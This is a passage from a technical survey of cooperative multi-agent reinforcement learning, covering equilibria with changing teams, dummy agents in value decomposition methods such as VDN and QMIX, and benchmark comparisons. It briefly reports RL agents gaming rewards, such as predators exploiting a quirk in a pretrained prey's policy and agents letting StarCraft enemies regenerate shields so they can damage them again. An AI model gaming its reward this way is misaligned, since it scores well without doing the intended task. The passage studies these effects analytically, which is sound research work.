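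The next step uses each player's best replies, which are the policies that achieve these values. Any random mixture of best replies is also a best reply, and a small change in the other players' policies can't add best replies far from the existing ones. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one joint policy in which each player's policy is a best reply to the others'. This joint policy is an equilibrium because no player can gain by deviating alone.

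Fink allows each player's list of actions to depend on the state, so a player can have a no-op as its only action. The padded game has $N$ players at every step, as the theorem requires. Removing the dummies' no-ops from its equilibrium gives an equilibrium of the original game, because present agents get the same returns in both games.

The theorem applies only when agents can observe the full state, although Sharma and colleagues call their games partially observable. Fink's players choose "with knowledge of the state", and the policies in the new proof are also functions of the full state. A warehouse robot that sees only two metres of aisle can't follow such a policy.

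A game with one robot and two states shows the problem. A parcel is always on the robot's left in one state and on its right in the other. The robot can't tell the states apart, and it earns 1 whenever it reaches toward the parcel. Sharma and colleagues define an equilibrium as a joint policy that no agent can improve on from any state. In an equilibrium, the robot's first move would therefore have to be left with certainty from the first state and right with certainty from the second. No policy based on the robot's observations can do both, so the game has no such equilibrium if policies are limited to those observations.

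Fink adds that the proof also works if players may only use policies from some closed convex set. This can hold only for sets that restrict each state separately, because the proof finds the best choice in each state separately. It doesn't cover the robot, which must act the same way in both states when no single rule is best in both, even though the policies that meet this requirement form a closed convex set.

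Weaker results hold under partial observability. If play ends after a fixed number of steps, each agent has finitely many possible histories and therefore finitely many deterministic policies. For a given distribution of starting states, Nash's original theorem for finite games then guarantees an equilibrium, though its policies depend on histories and generally aren't stationary. Proving that an equilibrium exists can be much harder when play has no fixed end. *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (2017) describes this as very difficult for the class of games it studies, so it analyses an infinite population and uses the result to find approximate equilibria for finite populations.

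Sharma and colleagues also prove a theorem about *subgame-perfect* equilibria in games with a fixed end where everyone sees all past actions. These equilibria remain equilibria in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. The proof treats every step as the start of such a part. This again requires agents to know the state, because otherwise they can't tell which of several possible situations they are in. Without that knowledge, a subgame-perfect equilibrium still exists, but if no smaller part of the game can be played as its own game, it is just an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

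### A cooperative team needs a single reward

The lemma gives each agent its own reward, whereas value decomposition learns from a single team reward. Even if all present agents receive the same reward, the padded agents' rewards are not identical, because absent agents receive zero. Suppose each present agent in the three-slot game receives the team's total reward. Under the best plan, agent 1 is present from the start and has a return of 25.2. Agent 3 arrives after two steps and misses the reward of 1 the team earned in the second step, so its return is 24.3.

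The difference matters more when agents leave. Suppose a robot can use the last of its battery to clear a blocked aisle, after which its teammates deliver 50 more parcels. If agents receive zero reward after they leave, the robot gets no reward for clearing the aisle. Cohen and colleagues use the term *posthumous credit assignment* for the difficulty of learning from rewards that arrive after an agent has left.

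A cooperative learner therefore needs a team reward that counts for the whole team, whichever slots are empty. One option is to add up the present agents' individual rewards:

$$R_{team}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i \in L(s)} R_i(s,\mathbf{a})$$

Absent agents have a reward of zero, so the sum over all $N$ slots equals the sum over the agents present. If the individual rewards are copies of one shared reward, adding them would count each parcel once per robot, so the designer should use the shared reward once instead of the sum.

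The choice of team reward can change the best policy. If the three-slot team maximises its total reward, it should spawn twice. If it maximises the average reward per present agent, it should never spawn, because that average cannot exceed 1 per step and agent 1 already earns 1 by working alone. Both rewards depend only on the state and the joint action, so the lemma applies to either. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that when a reward is split equally among the agents, each newcomer can reduce everyone's share, and the game may stop being fully cooperative.

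A stronger result than Fink's holds when the team has one reward and the state is fully visible. Garrido-Merchán points out that such a game is a single-agent problem over joint actions, so it has an optimal joint policy that is stationary and deterministic. This policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could improve its own return would also improve the team's. But many equilibria are not optimal, and a team can be stuck in one that keeps it too small.

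Suppose a depot has two slots. A lone robot can carry small parcels, earning 1 per step, or spend a step bringing in a second robot. Two robots earn 4 per step if both lift a heavy crate, lose 2 if only one tries, and earn 1 in total if both carry small parcels. If both robots' policies are to always carry small parcels and never bring in another robot, neither can gain by changing its own policy. Lifting the crate alone loses 2, and bringing in a robot that won't help lift it wastes a step. At a discount factor of 0.9, this equilibrium is worth 10, while bringing in the second robot and then lifting the crate together is worth 36. Knowing that an equilibrium exists is therefore little help in predicting how well a team will do.

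A team may need a convention even when every agent knows the optimal values, as with the crate that moves only if two robots push the same way. When two agents are present in the three-slot game, exactly one should spawn, and it doesn't matter which. If they choose separately, both may spawn or both may work. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents in this position generally need a shared tie-breaking rule or a shared source of randomness. If the agents can see the slot numbers, they can use a rule such as "the agent in the lower slot spawns".

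### Other ways to describe a changing team

An earlier formalism, the *extended Markov game*, uses no-ops for teams that change only between episodes. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) gives every agent an extra no-op action. In each episode, $k$ of the $n$ agents play normally, while the rest do nothing throughout and earn no reward. This suits tournaments such as the paper's simulated sumo experiment, where two of 25 wrestlers compete in each match and the other 23 do nothing. The padded game of Sharma and colleagues can represent an extended Markov game by adding a state entry that lists the participants and stays the same until the episode ends.

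In *n-agent ad hoc teamwork*, the team is also drawn once, at the start. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which some members come from a pool of agents that the learner doesn't control. Padding could represent the varying number of members, but it couldn't provide information about how the uncontrolled agents behave.

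*Absorbing states* are the usual way to handle agents that leave partway through an episode. Cohen and colleagues define an absorbing state as a special observation $o_i^{abs}$ that agent $i$ keeps after it leaves, whatever action it takes:

$$p(o_i^{abs} \mid o_i^{abs}, a_i) = 1 \ \text{ for every action } a_i$$

From then on, agent $i$'s actions have no effect on the rest of the environment. If $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the joint action without agent $i$'s entry, then

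$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The agent stays in its absorbing state until the team's episode ends. The special observation must differ from anything an active agent can observe, since otherwise the same observation could mean either that the agent is active or that it has left.

An agent in an absorbing state can still choose any of its actions, while a dummy in the padded game has only the no-op. With four of ten robots present and six actions each, the absorbing-state version has 60,466,176 joint actions, compared with 1,296 in the padded game. Each joint action of the four present robots appears in 46,656 copies that differ only in the actions chosen for the absent robots. These copies all have the same effect and value, so the best achievable return doesn't change. The rewards also differ, because in the model of Cohen and colleagues the shared reward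 goes to every agent, including those in absorbing states. The robot that used up its battery to clear the aisle still gets credit for the parcels its teammates deliver afterwards.

The *open Dec-POMDP*, which Jonathan Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib introduced in 2017, uses no dummies at all. In the version that Saleh Abadi and colleagues restate, there is a population of agents and a list of coalitions, the groups that may operate together. Only the members of the current coalition $I$ act and observe. A single set of probabilities determines the next state, the members' next observations and the next coalition:

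$$\phi(s', \mathbf{o}', I' \mid \mathbf{a}, s, I)$$

The model already gives the whole coalition the single shared reward that a cooperative learner needs. To write the model as a padded game, we replace the state $s$ with the pair $(s,I)$ and let $L$ return $I$. Absent agents then take no-ops and receive blank observations, and the earlier argument about trajectories applies if policies ignore the blanks.

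The open Dec-POMDP adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, so the best policy can depend on the time step even though the probabilities don't. In the three-slot game, an agent with one step left should work, because a new teammate would arrive too late to earn anything. With three steps left, it should spawn a teammate first, because the two can then earn 4 in total, whereas working alone earns 3. The agents therefore need to know how much time is left.

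Team membership can also be decided by a planner rather than by any single agent. *Power Indices for Team Reformation Planning Under Uncertainty* (Cohen and Mouaddib, 2019) models a planner that selects a team at every step, for example an excavator to clear the road to a burning house and then a fire engine to put out the fire. The padded game has no player that makes this choice, so the designer would have to add one, such as an agent that is always present and whose action determines which slots are filled at the next step.

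## Training a summed value when agents arrive and leave

A padded game always has $N$ players, so VDN can train on it without any change to the method. The sum has one term for each slot:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i \in L(s)} Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \sum_{i \notin L(s)} Q_i(h_i,\text{no-op})$$

The sum lists the present agents' terms first, then the dummies' terms. Each dummy has one legal action, which is always its best, and the dummies' total is the same whatever the present agents do. The joint value is therefore highest when each present agent takes its best action, just as it would be without dummies. With four of ten robots present and six actions each, the learner needs to compare only 24 utilities.

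The dummies still affect training, because their utilities count towards both the estimate and the target. The designer has to decide what those utilities should be.

### Zero dummies and learned dummies

With *zero dummies*, the learner fixes every dummy's utility at 0, which amounts to leaving dummies out of the sum. With *learned dummies*, the network outputs a utility for the no-op, and the learner trains it like any other utility.

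If the utilities are in a table with an entry for every slot, state and action, whether the dummies' utilities are learned or set to zero only affects how the agents split the joint value. We can add the dummies' total in each state to all of one present agent's utilities in that state, then set the dummies to zero. Every joint action keeps its value, and every agent ranks its actions as before.

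In the three-slot game, when agent 1 is alone, spawning is worth 25.2 and working for one more step first is worth 23.68. With zero dummies, these are agent 1's utilities. With learned dummies, agent 1's utilities settle at about 5.65 and 4.13, and each dummy's at about 9.78, if all entries start at 0 and training takes small steps. The totals are still 25.2 and 23.68, and agent 1 still prefers to spawn by 1.52, but the dummies for the two absent agents account for more than three quarters of the joint value.

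The table argument works only when at least one agent is present. If a warehouse has no robots for a minute before the next one arrives, the dummies' zero values sum to a joint value of 0, no matter how many parcels that robot will deliver. The designer can fix this without affecting any agent's choice by adding a learned term that depends only on the state.

A neural network doesn't have a separate entry for each state. It computes a dummy's utility from what the empty slot observes, which is a fixed blank. If all slots share one network without identities or memory, every dummy has the same utility $c$ in every situation. With $k$ agents present, the joint value is

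$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i \in L(s)} Q_i(h_i,a_i) + (N-k)\,c$$

Whether this helps depends on how the joint value changes with team size. Suppose a warehouse has ten slots, with dummies filling the empty ones, and the robots can't see how many robots are present. If the joint value is 5 per robot present, a utility of 5 for each robot and 0 for each dummy fits every team size. If there are only enough parcels for a joint value of 20 whatever the team size, a utility of 2 for every slot, including the dummies, fits. If the dummies were fixed at 0 in this second case, each robot's utility would have to be 5 in a team of four and 4 in a team of five, and the robots can't make that adjustment without knowing the team size.

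A single constant $c$ works less well when conditions vary. Suppose the joint value is 20 in quiet hours and 60 in busy ones, again for any team size. The ideal $c$ is then 2 in quiet hours and 6 in busy ones, but the blank observation is the same in both. If training settles on 4, the robots' utilities have to make up the difference. In a quiet hour, four robots would need utilities of −1 each and five would need 0, so each robot needs information about both how busy it is and how many robots are present.

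Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem with absorbing states. After an agent leaves, its team may do well or badly, so the training targets for the single absorbing observation vary widely. A separate absorbing observation for each outcome would help, but they point out that the outcome may not be known when the agent leaves.

A shared $c$ also learns faster than the other utilities. With six dummies, $c$ enters the sum six times, so its gradient is six times as large and each change in $c$ moves the sum six times as far. At a learning rate of 0.01, one update moves the dummies' total by 36% of the error, while four present agents with separate table entries would together move the sum by 4% of the error. An optimiser such as Adam changes these proportions, but the dummies can still absorb much of an error that should have changed the present agents' utilities.

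Published code doesn't always make this choice explicit. The QMIX code in PARL, a reinforcement learning library, computes utilities for all agents and selects the one for each agent's action. In a game where dead units take a no-op, they therefore become dummy agents with learned utilities. Sharma and colleagues say that their VDN sums the per-agent values, but they don't say whether the sum includes absent agents.

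### Credit for what happens after an agent leaves

With zero dummies, the estimate covers the agents present now, while the target covers those present at the next step, $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{i \in L(s')} \max_{a_i'} Q_i^{-}(h_i',a_i')$$

An agent that brings in a teammate gets credit for it because the target sums the utilities of the agents present at the next step. When agent 1 spawns a teammate in the three-slot game, the two agents present at the next step have utilities of 14 each and a joint value of 28, so the target is 0.9 × 28 = 25.2. If the code reused the current step's list of agents, it would leave out the new agent, the target would be only 12.6, and spawning would look like a bad move.

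The same formula handles posthumous credit assignment, as in the earlier example of a robot that uses the last of its battery to clear an aisle. Suppose robot 1 clears the aisle, receives no reward and leaves. At the next step, robot 2 delivers a parcel through the aisle for a reward of 1, and the episode ends. If robot 1 waits instead, no parcel arrives.

In VDN, the target for the last step is 1, and robot 2's utility for delivering rises to that value. The target for the first step is then

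$$y = 0 + 0.9 \times (1 + 0) = 0.9$$

If the first step's utilities start at 0, the error is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises both robot 1's utility for clearing the aisle and robot 2's utility for its own action to 0.09. If robot 1 sometimes clears the aisle and sometimes waits, while robot 2 always takes the same action, training with small steps settles at utilities of 0.6 for clearing, −0.3 for waiting and 0.3 for robot 2's action. Robot 1's utility for clearing is then 0.9 higher than its utility for waiting, which is the full discounted value of the parcel. Learned dummies give the same result, because robot 2's utility and the dummy's still sum to 1 at the last step.

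An independent learner gets no such credit if its own episode ends when it leaves. CleanMARL's documentation, which covers a library of multi-agent algorithms, gives the target for independent Q-learning as

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,(1-\text{done})\max_{a_i'} Q_i^{-}(h_i',a_i')$$

where "done" is 1 at the end of an episode. For robot 1's last action, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, the same as for waiting. If clearing the aisle had even a small cost, robot 1 would learn not to do it. These numbers are derived from the two update rules, not measured in an experiment.

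An independent learner can get the credit if robot 1 stays in an absorbing state and keeps receiving the team reward. But suppose robot 1 leaves equally often by clearing the aisle and by driving into a pit, after which robot 2 can't deliver anything. The absorbing state then has an average value of 0.5, so both actions get a target of 0.45. Remembering how it left would help robot 1 tell them apart. In VDN the targets are 0.9 and 0 without that memory, as long as robot 2 can see whether the aisle is clear.

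Cohen and colleagues observed the problem in a game called Dungeon Escape. The team needs a key held by a dragon and can get it only if one agent runs into the dragon, which removes both from the game. They trained agents with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy gradient method, but gave them no way to learn from rewards that came after they were removed. The agents escaped about half the time, when one of them hit the dragon by accident. Their average reward then declined during training, which suggests they were learning to avoid the dragon.

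Another solution is to add all the later rewards, discounted, to the departing agent's last reward. For robot 1, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach theoretically correct but warns that it can make the estimates noisier. The last reward then includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode, and the learner can't use a learned value to average it out.

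### What changes in the training code

For zero dummies, the earlier training step needs only a few additions:

```
for each step t of a stored episode:
    for each slot i:
        if a new agent has just taken slot i:
            reset the slot's recurrent summary in both networks
        if slot i has an agent in it:
            compute its utilities with both networks
for each step t:
    q    = sum of the chosen utilities of agents present at t
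    best = sum of the highest legal utilities of agents present at t+1
    y    = r + gamma * best      # y = r if the team's episode ends here
    adjust the current network to reduce (y - q)^2
```

As before, `q` comes from the current network and `best` from the older copy. The target drops the future value only when the whole team's episode ends. If the code dropped it whenever any agent left, robot 1 would again get a target of 0 for clearing the aisle.

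The network outputs a utility for every action, including illegal ones, so the code needs a *mask* to exclude those. The mask usually replaces their utilities with a very large negative number before the code takes the maximum. This matters most with learned dummies. Suppose a dummy's no-op has a utility of 0, but the network happens to output 3 for gripping. Without a mask, each dummy would add 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the target, and six dummies would add 16.2. Dummies never grip, so their experience would never correct the error.

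Computing the target requires the legal actions at the next step, so CleanMARL stores these in its replay buffer with the rest of the experience. Random exploration must also choose only legal actions. If an empty slot has no legal action, the large negative number used to mask illegal actions enters the sum and ruins the target. The designer must therefore either keep the no-op legal for that slot or leave the slot out of the sum.

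In the padded game, a new robot should start with an empty history, and a returning robot should continue its own. The code must therefore reset a slot's recurrent summary when a different robot takes the slot, and freeze it while the same robot is away charging. It must do this both while the robots are working and when it replays an episode in training, so it has to record when each new robot arrived.

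Some learners replay short chunks instead of whole episodes. By default, CleanMARL's recurrent VDN draws ten steps, uses the first seven to rebuild the summaries, and trains on the last three. If a robot arrives at the eighth step, its summary should start empty at that step, whatever happened in its slot during the first seven.

Agents may also need to know who is present. In their predator-prey game, Sharma and colleagues tell each agent the number of agents and prey, because this affects whether adding a teammate is worthwhile. In their foraging game, each agent sees a flag for every teammate that shows whether it is present. Without this information, a robot with zero dummies can't adjust its utility to the size of the team, as it had to when the supply of parcels limited the joint value to 20.

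### How the sum grows with the team

If each agent has a utility of 5, two agents have a joint value of 10 and ten have a joint value of 50. These values are right if the team reward also grows in proportion to the number of agents. Sharma and colleagues test two versions of the reward for catching prey, which is worth 5. In one, every agent present receives 5 for each catch, so ten agents receive 50 in total. In the other, the agents split the 5 equally, so the total is 5 for any team size.

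When the reward grows with team size, large teams dominate training. A 10% error in the summed value is 1 for the pair of robots and 5 for the team of ten. The loss squares these errors, so the larger team's error counts 25 times as much.

Overestimates also add up across agents. Each agent's highest utility tends to be too high, because taking the maximum tends to select an action whose utility random error has inflated. If this adds 0.5 to each agent's highest utility and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 0.9 too high with two agents and 4.5 too high with ten. Dummies don't add to this bias, since they have only one legal action.

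When dummy values are fixed at zero, the team's effective learning rate also changes as robots come and go. With tabular values and a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves the sum by 40% of the error when four robots are present and by 100% when ten are. With learned dummies, the sum always moves by 100% of the error, because all ten slots update.

One alternative is to average the utilities of the agents present instead of adding them. The number of agents is fixed when they choose their actions, so dividing by it doesn't change which joint action is best. An average suits a joint value that doesn't depend on team size. If that value is 20, every robot can have a utility of 20 whether there are four robots or ten. Dividing the reward by the number of agents, however, changes the goal, as it did for the three-slot team.

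### How existing software treats absent agents

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in StarCraft II that researchers use to compare cooperative methods. Units can die during a battle, but no new ones join, and the battle continues until one side has lost all its units or time runs out. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) specifies that dead units can take only the no-op, an action that does nothing, and that living units can't take it. A living unit can do nothing by taking a separate "stop" action. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that SMAC raises an error and stops if an agent chooses an unavailable action. *StarCraft+* (2025), a newer benchmark, also limits dead units to the no-op.

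SMAC gives a dead unit an all-zero observation. It also fills in zeros for any teammate that is dead or out of sight. Samvelyan and colleagues note that agents therefore can't tell a dead teammate from a distant one. Only the central state used in training covers all the units on the map.

Yu and colleagues studied how to handle dead units in MAPPO, a version of PPO in which a central network estimates values during training. This network's input combines information about the whole battle and about one agent. When the agent dies, the information about it becomes zeros, but the rest does not. Only about 20% of training steps include such inputs, so the network's estimates for them are likely to be poor. *Death masking* instead sets the whole input for a dead agent to zeros, except for the agent's identity.

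In SMAC, death masking clearly outperformed both keeping the full input and dropping the steps after death. It also reduced the network's prediction errors on most maps. Removing the agent's identity hurt performance on a map where units had different roles.

Yu and colleagues' result doesn't show that learned dummies work better than zero dummies. They compared a single absorbing observation with a more informative input that the network handled badly, and a rough average can be better than a poor prediction. The result therefore need not conflict with Cohen and colleagues' concern that a single absorbing observation has to cover many outcomes. Also, a dead agent's value in MAPPO affects only the training signal for that agent's own earlier actions, whereas a dummy's utility in VDN is part of the target for the whole team.

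General-purpose libraries tend to remove absent agents instead of padding. In PettingZoo, a Python library of multi-agent environments, a dead agent in a turn-based game can take only the empty action `None`, after which the library deletes the agent and its reward entry. For games where agents act simultaneously, PettingZoo's *Parallel API* steps all live agents and lets the list of agents grow or shrink.

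RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, works similarly. According to Ray's *Multi-agent environments*, the environment determines which agents start, arrive later or leave early, and a separate list contains every agent that might appear. Ray's *MultiAgentEnv API* describes an end flag for each agent and one for the whole environment, called `__all__`. A VDN learner should use `__all__` to determine when to drop the future value from its target.

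To use a fixed-size learner with either library, the designer has to add back the padding, with a blank observation and a no-op for every missing agent. The code must keep recording until the team's episode ends. If it always reads the team reward from agent 1's entry, it will miss everything the team earns after agent 1 leaves.

Cohen and colleagues list Unity's ML-Agents Toolkit as another library that explicitly supports agents that die or spawn. They tested their method on games built with the toolkit. It feeds only the active agents' observations to the central network, so it needs neither dummies nor a known maximum number of agents.

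Sharma and colleagues wrote their experiments in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for arrays of fixed shape. Padding suits JAX because it keeps the arrays the same size when an agent arrives. In their foraging game, each agent's observation has three numbers per food item, six per agent, and two other numbers. With four food items and a maximum of four agents, each observation has 38 numbers, however many agents are present.

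## Benchmark experiments with fixed teams

A sum of utilities can rank joint actions wrongly, and its values can diverge. The proofs don't show how often either problem arises in benchmark tasks. Experiments partly show this, but their results also depend on tuning, the number of training runs and how heavily a task penalizes failures to coordinate.

### The first VDN experiments

In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on three two-player games in small grid worlds:

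- In *Switch*, the agents start at different ends of a map, and each scores a point for reaching a goal at the other end. If they meet in a corridor, one has to back out.
- In *Fetch*, the team scores 3 points when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it drops the item off near the start. The agents do best if one reaches the pickup point as the other returns.
- In *Checkers*, an apple is worth 10 points if the first player eats it and 1 if the second does, while a lemon costs 10 or 1. The second player should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

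There were seven tasks, including three maps each for Switch and Fetch (open, one corridor and two corridors). Sunehag and colleagues trained nine architectures on each task, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes. The architectures differed in whether they decomposed the value, shared weights, gave agents their identities, passed information between the agents' networks or used a central controller.

The versions with value decomposition clearly outperformed both independent learners and a central learner that scored every joint action. Decomposition also helped a central controller that saw both agents' observations, but this controller did worse than less centralized agents trained with VDN.

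Weight sharing mattered most in Fetch with one corridor, where one agent became lazy with separate networks but the agents learned the task perfectly with a shared network and agent identities. Identities also helped in Switch. Weight sharing caused problems in Checkers because of the gap between the two players' rewards. Passing information between the networks generally made learning harder, since each agent had more input to process, but it was very useful in Checkers.

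The plot described earlier, in which each agent's utility mostly rose before its own pick-ups and drop-offs, comes from a single game of Fetch played by agents with shared weights, so it doesn't show how often training produces such a clear split.

The comparison was fairly even-handed, since every architecture used the same learning rate and layers of 32 units, and tuning the learning rate for each architecture made little difference overall. But the study used only two agents, so it couldn't show what happens as teams grow. The penalties for poor coordination in its games are also mild. Two agents that block a corridor lose time, whereas in the payoff game they lose 12 points if only one chooses the best action. The experiments therefore tested credit assignment more than the limits of representing the team's value as a sum.

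### StarCraft and the richer mixers

Much of the later research used StarCraft battles. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX outperformed VDN in these battles, and QMIX became a standard baseline for newer methods.

More recently, Baisero and colleagues compared VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and three versions of QFIX on SMACv2, a revised StarCraft benchmark that randomises the types of units in each battle. They trained each method for ten million steps on nine scenarios, covering three StarCraft races and teams of 5, 10 and 20. The QFIX versions had the highest average final returns, slightly ahead of QPLEX, followed by QMIX and then VDN. QPLEX did very well in some scenarios, but its training was unstable in two others.

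The ranking changes when methods are compared by the share of battles won. QPLEX then falls below VDN and QMIX, which are about equal, while QFIX remains competitive or better. In the scenario with ten Zerg units on each side, VDN matched QFIX on return but won fewer battles.

Return and win rate can disagree because the team reward counts damage as well as victories. Tao and colleagues point out a related problem in the original StarCraft code, which makes every reward positive. When enemies can regenerate their shields, agents can earn extra reward by letting them recover and damaging them again. Tao and colleagues removed this feature from their main StarCraft tests, but they also found a mismatch between return and win rate on SMACv2. Both groups prioritise return because the agents learn to maximise it. Baisero and colleagues' averages give a designer who cares about winning little reason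 to prefer QMIX to VDN.

Each method had only five runs per scenario, or 45 in total. To make better use of them, Baisero and colleagues estimated the probability that a random run of one method would beat a random run of another. Only QFIX built on VDN had a probability significantly above 50% against every other method. Tuning is unlikely to explain this result, because QFIX used settings that the library's developers had already optimised for the older methods.

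Network size doesn't explain QFIX's advantage over QMIX either. For teams of ten Protoss units, Baisero and colleagues enlarged QMIX's mixer from 83,000 parameters to 341,000, and its performance hardly changed. They also shrank the version of QFIX built on QMIX from 180,000 parameters to QMIX's original 83,000, and it performed as well as before.

No such test is possible for VDN's mixer, because it has no parameters. Baisero and colleagues could have enlarged the agents' networks instead, but they kept these the same. The experiments therefore don't separate three effects of adding QFIX to VDN: the joint value can take more forms, the model has more parameters, and the mixer has access to the full state during training.

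### Why StarCraft is easy on simple mixers

Tao and colleagues argue that StarCraft's rewards suit monotonic mixers. In one map, three units fight five enemies, each with 150 points of health and shields combined. The maximum return is 1,000, made up of 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. In a single step, a unit's action affects only the damage that unit does, so one poor choice rarely causes a large drop in return.

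Coordination still matters, because units win more easily if they attack the same enemy. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with two units and three enemies, A, B and C, where A is already weakened. The numbers show relative values:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| **Attack B** | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Attack C** | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
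| **No attack** | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No monotonic mixer can represent this table exactly, because a unit's second choice depends on which enemy its partner attacks. But with uniformly random data, attacking A has an average value of 0.875, compared with 0.775 for B or C and −1.225 for not attacking. So even with the best-fitting sum, both units attack A, which is the best joint action.

On the original StarCraft maps, Tao and colleagues counted how often each method had the best or worst final win rate, treating differences of up to 0.05 as ties. QMIX was among the best on three maps and the worst on one. QPLEX, which can represent many more joint values, was among the best on one and the worst on three. Baisero and colleagues ranked the two methods in the opposite order by return, but the two studies used different benchmark versions, code and training settings.

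Implementation also affected the results. Weighted QMIX did poorly on the map with five enemies, but it improved when Tao and colleagues gave it a different network for estimating the joint value and had the whole team explore at the same time. Without these changes, an experimenter might have blamed the method's weighting scheme for the entire gap.

### A task that punishes failed coordination

For a harder test, Tao and colleagues used a game in which eight predators chase eight prey. The team receives a reward of 10 if at least two predators choose "capture" on the same prey at the same step. If only one does, the team receives a penalty, which the researchers set at 0, 2 or 5.

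With no penalty, every method learned to catch prey. With a penalty of 2, QMIX learned to avoid capturing prey and earned a return of about 0, while Weighted QMIX still did reasonably well. With a penalty of 5, Weighted QMIX failed too. MRVF, the multi-round method that Tao and colleagues propose, had the best results.

They didn't test VDN, but the earlier analysis of the payoff game suggests what a sum would do. Suppose two predators are on the same square as a prey, each chooses "capture" with probability $p$, and the penalty is $c$. In the best-fitting sum, "capture" has a higher utility than the other actions if

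$$10p - c(1-p) > -cp, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{10+2c}$$

The threshold is 1/7 for a penalty of 2 and 1/4 for a penalty of 5. A predator that picks randomly among six actions chooses "capture" with probability 1/6, which is between the two. With fully random data, a sum would therefore favour capturing at a penalty of 2 but not at 5.

QMIX followed the same pattern when Tao and colleagues changed how it explored, even though it doesn't simply sum the agents' values. In the standard setup, the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. When they kept the rate at 1, or lowered it over a million steps, QMIX learned to capture prey at a penalty of 2. Neither change helped at a penalty of 5. QMIX's failure at the lower penalty was therefore partly due to the exploration schedule, and a comparison that used only the standard schedule would have underrated its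 mixer.

### Cooking with and without a richer mixer

Baisero and colleagues also trained each method 20 times on each of five layouts of Overcooked, a game in which agents prepare and serve dishes in a shared kitchen. Each agent sees the full state, so the difficulty lies in dividing up the work rather than gathering information.

QMIX performed worse than VDN on several Overcooked layouts, although it can represent every joint value that VDN can. QFIX built on QMIX performed best on the harder layouts. Baisero and colleagues suggest that simple methods do well in Overcooked because the agents don't have to coordinate tightly. One agent can fetch ingredients while another tends the pots, and a badly timed action delays the dish without ruining it.

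The tuning was slightly less equal than in the StarCraft tests because QFIX kept the older methods' settings but added a loss term that phased in its correction over the first 10% of training. The comparison omits QPLEX because the JaxMARL library doesn't include it.

JaxMARL is built for speed. One Overcooked run took between 15 minutes and an hour, compared with 5 to 20 hours for a StarCraft run. Run one after another, the 600 Overcooked runs would have taken about 17 days, and the 270 main StarCraft runs about 135 days. Faster software makes it practical to train each method 20 times instead of five, which gives a better estimate of how much results vary by chance.

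### When independent learners do better

Value decomposition doesn't always beat independent learning. Varela and colleagues compared VDN with independent Q-learning and with DVDN, their distributed version of VDN. Three of the ten tasks involve collecting food in a grid, three involve moving particles, and four use simulated robots. The table gives the results when every agent has its own network. Higher numbers are better, but the scales differ between tasks:

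| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | DVDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Particles: guard a target | 9.26 | 8.82 | 10.05 |
| Particles: spread out | −135.81 | −144.05 | −137.44 |
| Particles: catch a prey | 23.00 | 18.33 | 31.41 |
| Robots: guide others across terrain | −43.51 | −30.93 | −37.56 |
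| Robots: carry material | 12.81 | 21.82 | 18.07 |
| Robots: find and capture prey | 130.72 | 125.10 | 133.02 |
| Robots: warehouse | 21.99 | 23.65 | 28.74 |

Independent learners scored higher than VDN on four tasks, though the confidence intervals overlap on the task where agents guard a target. VDN's clearest advantages were in guiding other robots and carrying material, while its leads in foraging were small.

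Weight sharing made a larger difference in foraging than the choice between these two methods. Sharing a network raised VDN's foraging scores to 0.94, 0.79 and 0.56, and its warehouse score from 23.65 to 28.79. Varela and colleagues didn't train independent learners with a shared network, because their study is about agents that can't pool their training. So the results don't show how much of shared VDN's lead over the independent learners comes from summing the agents' individual values.

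Each score is a method's average over ten runs at whichever of 41 checkpoints had the highest average, so it does not reflect any decline later in training. Varela and colleagues tuned DVDN but gave the other two methods default settings from an earlier benchmark, which used two million training steps instead of five million. This gives DVDN an advantage and may partly explain why DVDN, which approximates VDN, sometimes beat it.

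A high score can also reflect a quirk of the task. In the particle game where three predators chase a prey, the prey follows a pretrained policy. DVDN's best team learned that the prey stood still when two predators ran away, which let the third bump into it repeatedly for reward.

### The case for not decomposing values

A method that never has to maximise over joint actions doesn't need a mixing function that satisfies IGM. One example is MAPPO, a policy gradient method. Yu and colleagues found that it often matched or outperformed value-based methods on StarCraft maps and other cooperative games. Policy gradient methods can also solve the XOR game.

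Tao and colleagues' results are less favourable to MAPPO. On StarCraft maps, its win rate rose more slowly than MRVF's and usually ended lower. MAPPO also needed a different network and inputs on one map. In the predator game, it did poorly when penalties were large, which Tao and colleagues attribute to its settling on joint policies that no agent can improve alone. Dropping the mixer therefore doesn't solve the coordination problem. But the comparison doesn't show that value decomposition in general beats MAPPO, because MRVF's agents share their provisional choices with each other before acting.

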